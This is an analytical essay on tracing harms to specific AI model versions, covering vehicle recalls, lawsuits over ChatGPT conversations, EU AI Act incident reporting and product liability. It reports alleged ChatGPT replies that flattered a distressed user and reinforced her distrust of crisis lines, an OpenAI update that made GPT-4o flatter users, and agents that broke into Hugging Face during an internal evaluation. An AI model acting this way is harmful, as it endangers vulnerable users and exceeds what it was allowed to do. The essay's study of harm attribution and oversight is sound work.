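If the vendor had instead picked customers at random to receive B first, the investigator could compare the two groups' rates. She wouldn't need to assume parallel trends, because only chance would make the groups differ beforehand.

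### What distorts the counts

Harms take time to happen and to be reported. The customer received her advice on 10 June, fell ill days later, and alerted the chain later still. If she had complained on 18 June, a count by date of complaint would have wrongly assigned the harm to B with the filter. Each harm should therefore count against the version that wrote the reply. The latest version will also look safer than it is at first, because some of its harms have not yet led to a complaint.

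Publicity about a fix can increase reports of harm even when the fix works. Suppose a fix halves the number of harms, but news coverage of it raises the share that people report from 2% to 6%. Reports then rise by 50%. The investigator could compare complaints from before and after the coverage about something the fix couldn't have affected, such as late deliveries. If those also tripled, the increase in harm reports probably came from the coverage.

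Harm rates are also hard to compare between versions when users choose which one to use. ChatGPT's paying users could keep some older models after newer ones arrived, and those who did may have been more attached to the chatbot or used it for more personal conversations. A higher harm rate among them could come from these differences rather than from the old model. Following the same people before and after the company switched everyone to a new model would avoid this problem, but other changes made at the same time could still affect the results.

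Outsiders often can't calculate a rate of harm because only the provider knows how many people used each version. A weekly user total for ChatGPT doesn't show how many people used each model or snapshot, or how many talked to it while in distress.

### Version fields in incident reports

AI incident databases are a poor source for these counts. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely heavily on press reports, and a database entry can't be more specific about the version than the articles behind it. The draft form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* has a field for the model version, but a draft can't show how often people would fill it in. No published figure appears to exist for how often any of these databases records an exact version.

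The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driverless systems or driver assistance. According to NHTSA's guide to the published data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a 2023 amendment replaced a single version field with three, for the overall system, its hardware and its software. For each field, the company can answer "unknown" or claim that the version is confidential. Versions claimed as confidential are redacted in the public file.

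Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that companies could claim confidentiality for only three items: the version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA can therefore count crashes by version in cases where the public can't.

Even a mandatory field can contain errors. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as a driverless system, or the reverse, and a software version is easier to get wrong. The published data also include several reports of some crashes, and a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may learn of more crashes than its competitors do. Most importantly, the data include the crashed car's odometer reading but not the distance that other cars drove on the same software, which is needed to turn a count of harms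 into a rate.

### Waymo's school-bus fault

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, could link a fault to a single software release because it owned every car and knew what software each one ran. It described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars were designed to avoid blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

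Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such incidents. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 citations dated from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions.

Waymo had good evidence for this explanation: a mechanism, a rise in the rate after the release reached most cars in mid-September, and a record of each car's software. But the fault may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, which suggests that at least one came before the August release. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Atlanta and Austin had counted a combined 26 incidents by 5 December. Some of these may not have led to citations,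 so the difference between 26 and 12 doesn't measure how many had another cause.

Waymo rolled out the fix in stages, so it is difficult to say which incidents came after it. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Austin's school district reported five November incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. The last of the six Atlanta cases was on 11 November, halfway through the rollout. An incident during the rollout counts against the fix only if the car involved already had it.

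Some incidents clearly happened after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, is examining one in Austin on 12 January 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a review of the fix in November 2026 because most known incidents had happened after Waymo completed it.

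That majority doesn't show that the fix made no difference, because the period after it was much longer. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says that Waymo drives about 2 million miles a week in total. Suppose this stayed constant and there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it.

| Invented incident counts | Weeks | Million miles | Incidents | Per million miles |
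|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release in wide use | 9 | 18 | 20 | 1.1 |
| After the fix | 51 | 102 | 30 | 0.3 |

The rate would have fallen by almost three-quarters, even though 60% of the incidents came after the fix. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can pass a stopped school bus only when there is one on the road. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays. The number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus would be a much better denominator.

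Cameras mounted on the buses recorded the Waymo incidents in Austin, as Good Morning America reported, so detection didn't depend on a passenger or driver deciding to complain. That is a clear advantage over most chatbot harms, though publicity could still have led the district to review more footage.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued a five-part software update that included larger warnings and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, the agency had identified 20 crashes of cars with the update installed by May 2024. Nine cars hit something in their path, six lost grip on the road, and in five the driver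 accidentally switched off automatic steering.

The update didn't prevent every crash of these kinds, since twenty occurred. Nobody can tell from that count whether it prevented any, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the firmware version at each crash and for weekly mileage in three groups: Autopilot in use with the update, Autopilot in use without it, and Autopilot not in use. It also asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021.

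With these figures, NHTSA could estimate the trend before the recall and test for a drop afterwards. Miles driven without Autopilot could control for weather and traffic, which affect both kinds of driving. If Tesla's cars had 40 crashes before the update and 20 over the same Autopilot mileage after it, the rate ratio would be 0.5, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.86. That would be fairly strong evidence that the later period was safer.

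Comparing cars with and without the update would be less reliable. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 of 2,031,220 cars (90%) as updated in the first report, and almost 99% by the end of 2025. The few cars still without the update may be rarely driven or seldom connected to the internet, so they are a poor control group.

Even a clear fall in the rate would leave three doubts about its cause:

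- Cars with the update didn't all have the same protection. One part was an optional way of switching on Autopilot, and drivers could turn that option off again. Tesla also later changed the sensitivity of another part.
- Tesla released separate updates that weren't part of the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. A fall in the number of cars losing grip might be due to that update.
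- Suspensions remove some inattentive drivers from Autopilot's mileage. The crash rate with Autopilot in use could fall while those drivers crash just as often without it, so NHTSA should also look at all miles combined.

A direct test can help with the first doubt. NHTSA covered the camera that monitors the driver and found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update. This is evidence against one way the update might have worked, but it applies only to warnings given while the camera is covered.

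NHTSA has also relied on simpler evidence, closing an investigation into Tesla's power steering after it found that complaints fell following software release 2023.38.4, according to The EV Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering investigation*. The software was meant to prevent damage to circuit boards. Complaints could also have fallen because the most vulnerable boards had already failed and been replaced. Comparing cars of the same age with and without the release would help separate the two explanations.

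### Harm that builds up over months

The methods described so far assign each harm to one version. This doesn't work if a person uses a chatbot for a year and gradually comes to rely on it, because the provider may replace the model several times in that period.

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) presents the family's allegations.

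| Date | Model, according to the complaint | Alleged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | ChatGPT-3.5 | Practical questions about computers |
| March 2024 | Before GPT-4o | She discloses suicidal thoughts and receives appropriate replies, including advice to contact a crisis line |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o becomes her default | Replies remain appropriate during 2024 |
| January 2025 | GPT-4o after two updates | A reply to a disclosure about self-harm still encourages her to seek human contact |
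| April 2025 | GPT-4o, with another update that OpenAI soon withdraws | Replies become more agreeable and encourage her to keep talking to the chatbot |
| June and July 2025 | GPT-4o after further updates | Replies support her distrust of crisis lines and her hopelessness, though some still suggest outside help |

The complaint reports about 41 expressions of suicidal thoughts between January 2024 and July 2025. The earliest came before GPT-4o existed, so GPT-4o can't have caused her first suicidal thoughts. It could still have made her suicidal thinking worse or failed to direct her to help.

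The dates also limit what the withdrawn April update can explain. The complaint's first example of a flattering reply from this period is dated 21 April, but OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. If both dates are right, an earlier version produced that reply. The most serious alleged replies came in June and July, about two months after OpenAI withdrew the update, so the update can't have produced them, although it could have increased her reliance on the chatbot.

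Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened* reports that the family of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, alleges that OpenAI weakened its guidelines on self-harm in February 2025 and that his use of ChatGPT then surged. New guidelines don't necessarily mean a new model version, so this before-and-after comparison may not be between two versions.

If a change makes someone use a chatbot more, measuring harm per hour of use can hide part of the harm. Suppose a user goes from one hour a day to four and still receives one harmful reply every ten hours of use. The hourly rate stays the same, but the user now receives 2.8 harmful replies a week instead of 0.7. If the change caused the extra use, it also caused the extra harmful replies. An investigator should therefore report harm per person as well as harm per hour.

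### What a before-and-after pattern in one user can show

A change in one person's conversations after an update is a reason to test the update, but the update may not have caused the change. The person's life may have got worse at the same time. The Carrier complaint mentions a difficult breakup shortly before the January 2025 disclosure and an argument with her partner shortly before her death. Greater distress may also lead someone to use the chatbot more and write messages that are harder to answer safely, which would explain both the heavier use and the worse replies.

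The conversations themselves cover only two of the four combinations an investigator needs.

| | Model of March 2024 | Model of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from March 2024 | Appropriate replies, according to the complaint | Unknown |
| Messages from June 2025 | Unknown | Harmful replies, according to the complaint |

A replay could fill in the other two. If the 2024 model also replied badly to the 2025 messages, the change in the messages would matter more than the change of model. If it replied well, the newer model would be the more likely cause. The investigator would have to run the messages with and without ChatGPT's stored notes about the user, because those notes carry the effects of earlier conversations into later ones.

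An OpenAI spokesperson said the filing indicated that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026). OpenAI may still have the weights, so a replay might be possible, but OpenAI's cooperation would be essential. The complaint describes several updates to GPT-4o over this period, so "an earlier version" may not refer to a single set of weights.

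A replay can show that one model would have answered better, but not how the person would have responded to a better answer. Therapists' notes, messages to friends and earlier crises may provide evidence about that, though the evidence may conflict.

Other users' cases are weaker evidence than they might seem. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes Zane Shamblin, whose family also alleges that he came to harm after ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o. In June 2026, KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* put the number of similar lawsuits at 18. But GPT-4o became the default for a huge number of people, so anyone who started using ChatGPT before May 2024 and came to harm in 2025 had probably been moved to GPT-4o before the harm, whether or not GPT-4o contributed.

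Families whose relatives came to no harm don't sue, so the rate of harm can't be calculated from the lawsuits. A better study would take users with similar early disclosures, whatever happened to them later, and compare those who received an update early with those who received it late. Only OpenAI has the data for this, and the study would need strict privacy protection.

### Dividing responsibility between versions

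If several versions contributed to one harm, someone may want to assign each a share of it. In the pharmacy case, this could divide responsibility between the developer and the vendor. When one company made every version, the shares are more useful for deciding what to fix.

Suppose a person used versions P, Q and R in turn over eighteen months. An investigator grades every reply, then uses replay to estimate how many of the harmful replies a chosen safer model would also have given.

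| Invented figures | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful replies | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Expected from the safer model | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Added harmful replies | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Share by exposure | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share by first sufficient cause, if ten replies are enough | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Share by added risk | 0% | 25% | 75% |

**Dividing by exposure** gives each version a share of the harm equal to its share of total use. This requires only usage logs, so it may be the only option when the old versions no longer run. But it counts an hour of computer help the same as an hour of conversation about suicide. In the Carrier chronology, it would give the 2023 model a share of the harm for answering technical questions. Counting only conversations about distress would help, but a version that answered all of them well would still get a share.

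**Attribution by first sufficient cause** assigns all responsibility to the version in use when the accumulated exposure first became enough to cause the harm. If ten harmful replies are enough and P gave six, Q is responsible because its fourth harmful reply reaches the threshold. The rule suits harms with a known threshold, such as an overdose. Nobody knows how many replies it takes to harm a particular person psychologically, and raising the assumed threshold from 12 replies to 13 moves all responsibility from Q to R. The rule also ignores whatever happens after the threshold, even if later replies made the injury worse or a better version could have reversed it.

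**By added risk.** Each version's share is its part of the harmful replies beyond those expected from the safer model. This method comes closest to measuring the counterfactual difference each version made, but the result depends on the alternative chosen. If the alternative is no chatbot, all 22 harmful replies count, and P's share rises from zero to 27%. The calculation also assumes that every harmful reply does equal damage, whenever it occurs.

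That assumption is weakest for the kind of harm alleged in these lawsuits. Suppose R's replies were dangerous only because the person had already come to trust the chatbot over hundreds of hours with P. Removing either version would then have prevented the harm, yet the added-risk method gives P no share. P's replies may have been no worse than the safer model's, and the safer model might have built the same trust. To find out, the investigator would have to compare people who began with different versions and later moved to R.

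## Duties to preserve, report and re-test after a change

A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice should stop that advice at once, but a quick fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The pharmacy's vendor put a filter in front of B. If it had instead retrained B and overwritten the old weights, nobody could have tested the customer's question on the version that answered her.

### What Article 73 restricts

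Article 73 of the EU's AI Act addresses this conflict for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI used for hiring or credit scoring. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, presumably the vendor in the pharmacy case. Paragraph 6, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

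The provider must inform the authorities but doesn't need to wait for their permission. Article 73 also doesn't require it to keep a copy of the old system. A provider could therefore tell the authorities it was about to overwrite B and then do so, unless they intervened quickly.

The wording probably covers repairs too, though it leaves some doubt. It restricts an "investigation", so a vendor could argue that its filter was only a fix, but the same paragraph treats corrective action as part of the investigation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes a broader ban in the Commission's draft guidance, under which a provider may not alter the system during the investigation without telling the authorities if the change could affect the analysis, whatever its purpose.

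### Deadlines and the causal link

A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. In any case, it must report by a deadline that depends on the harm and runs from the day it becomes aware of the incident. General-purpose models have a separate timetable, set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

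| Incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| After the first report | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Updates every 4 weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

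Suppose Article 73 applied to the pharmacy chatbot and the vendor heard of the customer's injury on 16 June. Its report would be due by 1 July, a week before the investigator started work. The vendor couldn't wait for a replay to show that B raised the risk, or for a probability of necessity above one half. A transcript containing the advice and a hospital record of paracetamol poisoning would probably be enough to establish a "reasonable likelihood". The vendor could submit a first report without settling the cause, and complete the report later.

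The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance also treats an indirect causal link as sufficient. In one of its examples, an AI system analyses a patient's condition incorrectly, and the harm follows only after a clinician acts on the analysis. The customer's decision to take the tablets would therefore not excuse the vendor from reporting.

The draft sets a higher threshold for reporting breaches of fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), providers have to report only breaches that interfere significantly with protected rights on a large scale, such as credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. One rejected application isn't enough to show this, so the provider would need to count outcomes by group and, if the system had changed, by version.

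Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one system and one cause. They give the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. This is a fair criticism of the guidance, but the Act's definition covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so a provider can't refuse to report merely because another system contributed. It is less clear which of several providers should report and how they would combine what each knows.

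Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but it was still a draft on the Commission's page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), at the end of May 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own guides. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, one of them recommends regular performance tests and continuous monitoring with automatic alerts, which would help a provider notice when a system's behaviour changed.

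### What the 2026 delay changes

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the law postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

This may also postpone Article 73, though that is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as applying to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the EU's institutions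 had only a provisional deal, counted incident reporting among the delayed duties. Reporting will probably be delayed in practice, but a cautious provider would start preparing for it now.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act will cover operators of systems already in service before the new dates only if the design changes significantly after those dates. A company could therefore keep an old system exempt by leaving it unchanged, while fine-tuning might bring it under the Act. This gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor.

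Even without the delay, Article 73 would probably not cover the pharmacy customer's injury, because answering customers' questions for a shop isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), no longer includes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance. A chatbot intended for questions about deliveries and opening hours might fit that description even if customers also asked it about medicines. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, Article 73 would require reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because EU law on medical devices has its own reporting rules for injuries.

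### General-purpose models

The developer of version A may have duties even if the vendor has none. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the products built on them. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities. A model usually falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

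These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how providers can comply. The table's deadlines for general-purpose models come from this regime. The Commission has also issued an incident form for these models, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reported.

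In the pharmacy case, the developer might therefore be the only company with a duty to report and also the one that knows least about the incident. It can't see the vendor's logs and may never have run B, so it has nothing to report unless the vendor or the chain tells it about the injury.

The Code covers model documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates, but Abraham and Bucknall criticise the EU's rules for relying on terms such as "material" change without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's website, suggests treating updates the way the Code treats "safely derived" models, those made from a model that has already been assessed. A provider wouldn't have to start its assessment again for an update that adds no capabilities and weakens no safety features.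 But the provider often can't know whether an update has weakened a safety feature until it tests the new version.

An early test of these rules came in July 2026, when agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security evaluation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. They note that OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but warn that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident demonstrates the need for better information-sharing requirements. One of the two models was unreleased, so a reporting form could have identified it by an internal identifier or a hash of its weights, but not by a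 product name alone.

### When a change creates a new provider

A company that changes someone else's AI can take over the provider's legal duties. For high-risk systems, this happens when the change is a "substantial modification", which broadly means one that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change also requires a new assessment.

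The Commission published guidelines for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under a passage that PYMNTS quotes, a downstream developer becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

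Suppose the developer trained A on 15 trillion tokens. The vendor then fine-tuned it on 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 150 million tokens. Each token takes about the same computation in training and fine-tuning, so the vendor used about 0.001% of the original computation. To reach a third of the original, it would have had to train on 5 trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as many as it used.

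The June fine-tuning nevertheless raised the harmful-reply rate from 2% to 10% in the invented replay, and in real experiments even small, seemingly harmless fine-tunes have weakened a model's safety. A company could also exceed the threshold without making its model more dangerous, for example by using half the original computing power to teach it Icelandic.

A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and thousands of small businesses avoid becoming model providers just because they adapted a model to their own documents. The threshold determines only who has a model provider's duties, so a company can still be negligent when its fine-tuning falls below it. Because the underlying test is whether the change is significant, a regulator might also argue that a small fine-tune which removed a model's safeguards had significantly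 changed its systemic risk. The vendor's fine-tuning would be a weak example, since bad advice about cold remedies is very different from the large-scale harms the category is meant for.

A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. If the original actually took 10²⁶ FLOP, the fixed threshold is ten times lower than the ordinary one, so a large modifier has good reason to ask the developer for the actual compute figure.

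Passing the threshold usually brings limited duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the new provider has to document only its own modification, including the data it added. But if the model carries systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines treat all of a developer's later training, including fine-tuning after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer had made B itself, A and B would legally be one model, even though they are separate versions with different weights and harmful-reply rates. A company's claim to have evaluated "the model" may therefore be true of A but give a customer no information about B.

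### Which updates deserve a new test

Developers update models so often that fully assessing every update would be a heavy burden. *Proportional oversight*, by the policy organisation The Future Society, examined 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 4.8% of updates focused on improving safety and security, while 61.1% could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features or capabilities or making a model available to more users.

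Neither figure measures harm. The 61.1% depends on the type of update, which can include a launch on a new platform, such as putting the Gemini app on iPhones. The 4.8% leaves out updates that improved safety along with other things and updates that the companies didn't announce. The article represents its authors' views and not necessarily the OECD's.

The article recommends a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or reach new platforms, and a simpler assessment or none for minor improvements. If the updates that need a comprehensive assessment are roughly the 61.1%, each of the five companies would have had to complete about one a month. That seems feasible for a large developer if it can automate much of the testing.

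More seriously, sorting updates by their purpose misses side effects. The vendor would probably have called its June fine-tuning a minor improvement in how the chatbot talks to customers. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

Abraham and Bucknall would instead base a provider's duties on measured behaviour and on which part of the system changed. They propose three triggers.

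| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget per reply or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

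In the pharmacy case, the filter of 17 June would set off the component trigger, whatever its effect. The June fine-tuning would set off the capability trigger only if the safety test included questions about doses. If it didn't, the fine-tuning might still set off the drift trigger, because conversational training tends to change the style of replies on every subject. The vendor would then only have to update its documentation.

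Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and choosing real ones would be difficult. Suppose a safety test has 100 prompts, the model has a 90% chance of refusing each, and a 5-percentage-point change in the refusal rate sets off the trigger. Two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least that much nearly 30% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, they almost never would.

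Providers could also game a fixed threshold. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company might optimise for the prompts in the official test while its model's behaviour changed on other prompts. For example, the vendor could train B to refuse questions about the ten medicines in the test without changing how it answers questions about other medicines. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but expect this to only reduce the problem.

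A company could also divide a large change into small ones. If the trigger is a rise of 2 points in the harmful-reply rate, five updates that each add 1.5 points would raise the rate by 7.5 points without setting it off. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version, rather than the previous version, would set off the trigger at the second update, when the total rise reaches 3 points.

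The component trigger is harder to game because it has no threshold, but it relies on the provider to admit a change. Outsiders could check by testing the system regularly, but most companies in the Silent Updates Scorecard restrict benchmarking in their terms. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

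### A workable order of steps

A provider can usually stop the harm quickly and still preserve the evidence if it works in this order:

1. **Copy the state.** The vendor saves B's weights, the system prompt, the filters, the settings, the documents the chatbot could look up and the serving software. It suspends the automatic deletion of logs and deposits hashes of everything with an outside body. If it made B with LoRA, it also needs A. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive.
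2. **Contain the harm with a change that it can undo.** It can block replies about doses, send those questions to a pharmacist or switch the chatbot off. If copying would take hours and customers are at risk, containment comes first, since switching off a chatbot need not delete anything. Going back to A is tempting but needs a test beforehand, because A gives the same advice in 2% of runs.
3. **Notify.** The vendor tells the authority, where the law requires it, what happened, which version answered, what it has done so far and what it plans to change. It also asks the developer, the hosting company and the pharmacy chain to preserve their own records.
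4. **Investigate on the copy, then repair.** The investigator replays the question and swaps components without touching the live system. The vendor tests the repaired version on the customer's question and on private variants of it, and keeps B until any legal claims are over.

The copy also reduces the conflict with Article 73, which restricts only alterations that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the vendor can restore the system of 10 June exactly, putting a filter in front of the live chatbot arguably does not affect that evaluation. An authority might disagree, so the vendor should still send a short notice before making the change if it can do so without leaving customers at risk.

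A copy of the files isn't always enough to preserve evidence of a fault. One of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 appeared only with certain batch sizes and depended on which operations ran before it. For a fault like that, a provider would also have to save records of the traffic, and perhaps take one affected server out of public use without restarting or updating it.

Few companies will manage all this in the first hours after a complaint without preparing for it. Latham & Watkins advise providers to include preserving evidence in their incident plans and to assign responsibility for it in advance. For the pharmacy's vendor, that would mean deciding before the June release who may overwrite a model version and who must approve the change.

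## Liability for a version that has since been changed

A company that has fixed its chatbot can still owe compensation for harm the old version caused. The pharmacy's vendor added its filter a week after the chatbot gave the customer harmful advice, so the filter doesn't change what she was told. Whether her lawyer may use the filter as evidence against the vendor depends on the court and the kind of claim she brings.

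### What a claimant has to prove

The customer has to prove that a company was careless or its product was defective, that this caused her injury, and that she suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, which clearly includes liver damage.

A negligence claim concerns whether the company was careless, which could depend on whether the vendor asked B about doses before releasing it. Strict liability concerns the product, so even a careful company can lose. Under the Californian rule, reproduced in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, a manufacturer is strictly liable if it places an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. In 1972 the Supreme Court of California held that the claimant doesn't also have to prove that the defect made the product unreasonably dangerous.

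A negligence claim depends on what the vendor did and knew before 10 June, and a defect claim depends on the version of the chatbot that answered her that day.

The replay compared B with A, but a court deciding whether a defect caused the injury would compare B with a chatbot that lacked the defect, perhaps one that always refers such questions to a pharmacist. All of B's harmful replies would then count as avoidable, so the probability of necessity for the reply would be 1 instead of between 0.8 and 1. If there is still a 60% chance that a safe reply would have stopped her from taking both products, the probability that a chatbot without the defect would have spared her the injury is 0.6, which is above one half whatever one assumes about A's random numbers.

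### The EU's new product liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write the directive into national law. It covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud.

The vendor might argue that bad advice is only information, since one of the European Union's recitals (the explanations that precede the articles) excludes information such as the content of e-books. The customer could answer that software, not a person, wrote the advice, and that the same recital says software can cause damage through its execution.

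A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts normally consider the date the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control afterwards, the date that control ended. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so the vendor still controlled its chatbot on 10 June. The vendor couldn't escape liability by showing that the chatbot was safe when it launched in March.

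| What changed | Effect under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own update introduces a defect | The manufacturer is liable |
| The manufacturer fails to supply an update needed for safety | The manufacturer is liable for the resulting defect |
| The owner doesn't install a safety update | The manufacturer is generally not liable for the missing update |
| Another company substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it | That company is liable as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the damage came from a part it didn't affect |
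| A better version comes out later | This alone doesn't make the old version defective |

The rule on missing updates could matter if the vendor knew about the problem earlier. If another customer had complained about the same advice on 5 June, the vendor would have had five days to block such replies before this customer asked her question. The recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article refers to updates needed to maintain safety.

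A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but its own ignorance isn't enough. B gave the harmful reply in 10% of runs, so asking the customer's question 30 times would have had a 96% chance of revealing the defect. Combining painkillers with cold remedies is not an obscure subject for a pharmacy, which weakens the objection that the vendor would first have had to think of the question.

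### When fine-tuning is a substantial modification

Where product-safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the Directive applies a two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also alter the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. Computing power is not part of the test, so a fine-tune far below the EU's one-third compute threshold for general-purpose models could still be a substantial modification.

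The vendor's June fine-tuning meets the second condition because it raised the harmful-reply rate from 2% to 10%. It is less certain whether it meets the first. A developer that sells fine-tuning access must have foreseen that customers would fine-tune its model, but perhaps not that the model would stop referring people to a pharmacist.

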